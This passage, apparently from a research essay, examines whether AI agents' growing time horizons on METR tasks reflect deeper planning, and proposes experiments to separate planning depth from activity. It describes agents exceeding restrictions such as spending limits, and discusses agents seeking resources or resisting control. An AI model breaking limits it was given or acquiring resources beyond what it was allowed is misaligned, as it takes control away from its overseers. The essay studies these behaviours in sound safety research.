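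The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put GPT-5's anywhere between about 1 and 5 hours.

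METR states that its time-horizon measure describes a task's difficulty, not the time an AI system spends on it. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model works for two hours or plans two hours ahead. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer actions.

A model's time horizon can also grow without any change in its search depth. Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead, gets each step right with probability *q*, and fails if it makes a single mistake. It completes a task of *n* steps half the time when *qⁿ* = 1/2, which gives

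n = ln 2 / (−ln q)

If any mistake fails the task, an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, the length rises to 693 steps, although the agent still looks only one step ahead. Real agents can also notice and correct mistakes, which lets them finish longer tasks without planning further ahead. Dreamer, for example, completed long tasks in Minecraft after training on much shorter imagined sequences.

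Planning may still contribute to a longer time horizon. METR's tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. An agent that anticipates those problems may do better, but its time horizon also reflects its knowledge, accuracy and ability to recover from errors.

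Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, varied task length more directly. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so repeating a failed action doesn't make the task longer. They then extended tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining separate tasks. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude models, failures of planning and memory became dominant as tasks grew longer. One agent that reliably moved a single block failed completely when it had to carry out three steps in a row.

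They recorded why agents failed, but not whether the agents sought resources or resisted control. One of the failures they describe would complicate a study of those behaviors, because agents on long tasks sometimes forget a restriction they received at the start. An agent that has forgotten a spending limit may exceed it, and someone who saw only the outcome might conclude that it acquired resources deliberately. Longer tasks can therefore lead agents to break more restrictions even if their planning and goals stay the same.

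### Varying planning depth by itself

An experiment based on the tool example from the first section could more cleanly separate deeper planning from greater activity. Researchers could give an agent a long task and a resource that takes several steps to obtain, such as a faster program that it has permission to install. They would run the same model at several levels of reasoning effort and vary how many steps pass before the resource makes up for the delay in obtaining it. If more effort leads to deeper planning, the agent should begin to obtain the resource even when the benefit comes later. If more effort only makes the agent more active, it should obtain the resource more often regardless of when the benefit comes, even when the resource is useless. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' comparison of useful and useless shortcuts provides a model for the version with a useless resource.

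If researchers started with a resource the agent is allowed to use, its willingness to follow rules would not affect the result. They could later forbid the resource and repeat the restriction during the task, so that they don't mistake forgetting the restriction for choosing to break it.

Changing reasoning effort would still change search depth only indirectly. An external search program, like those that use language models to play board games, can set an exact limit on the number of future steps while keeping the model and the scores the same. This would isolate the effect of search depth, but only for agents that choose their actions through such a program. In most language-model agents, the model itself determines how far ahead to look, and it may do part of this without writing it down.
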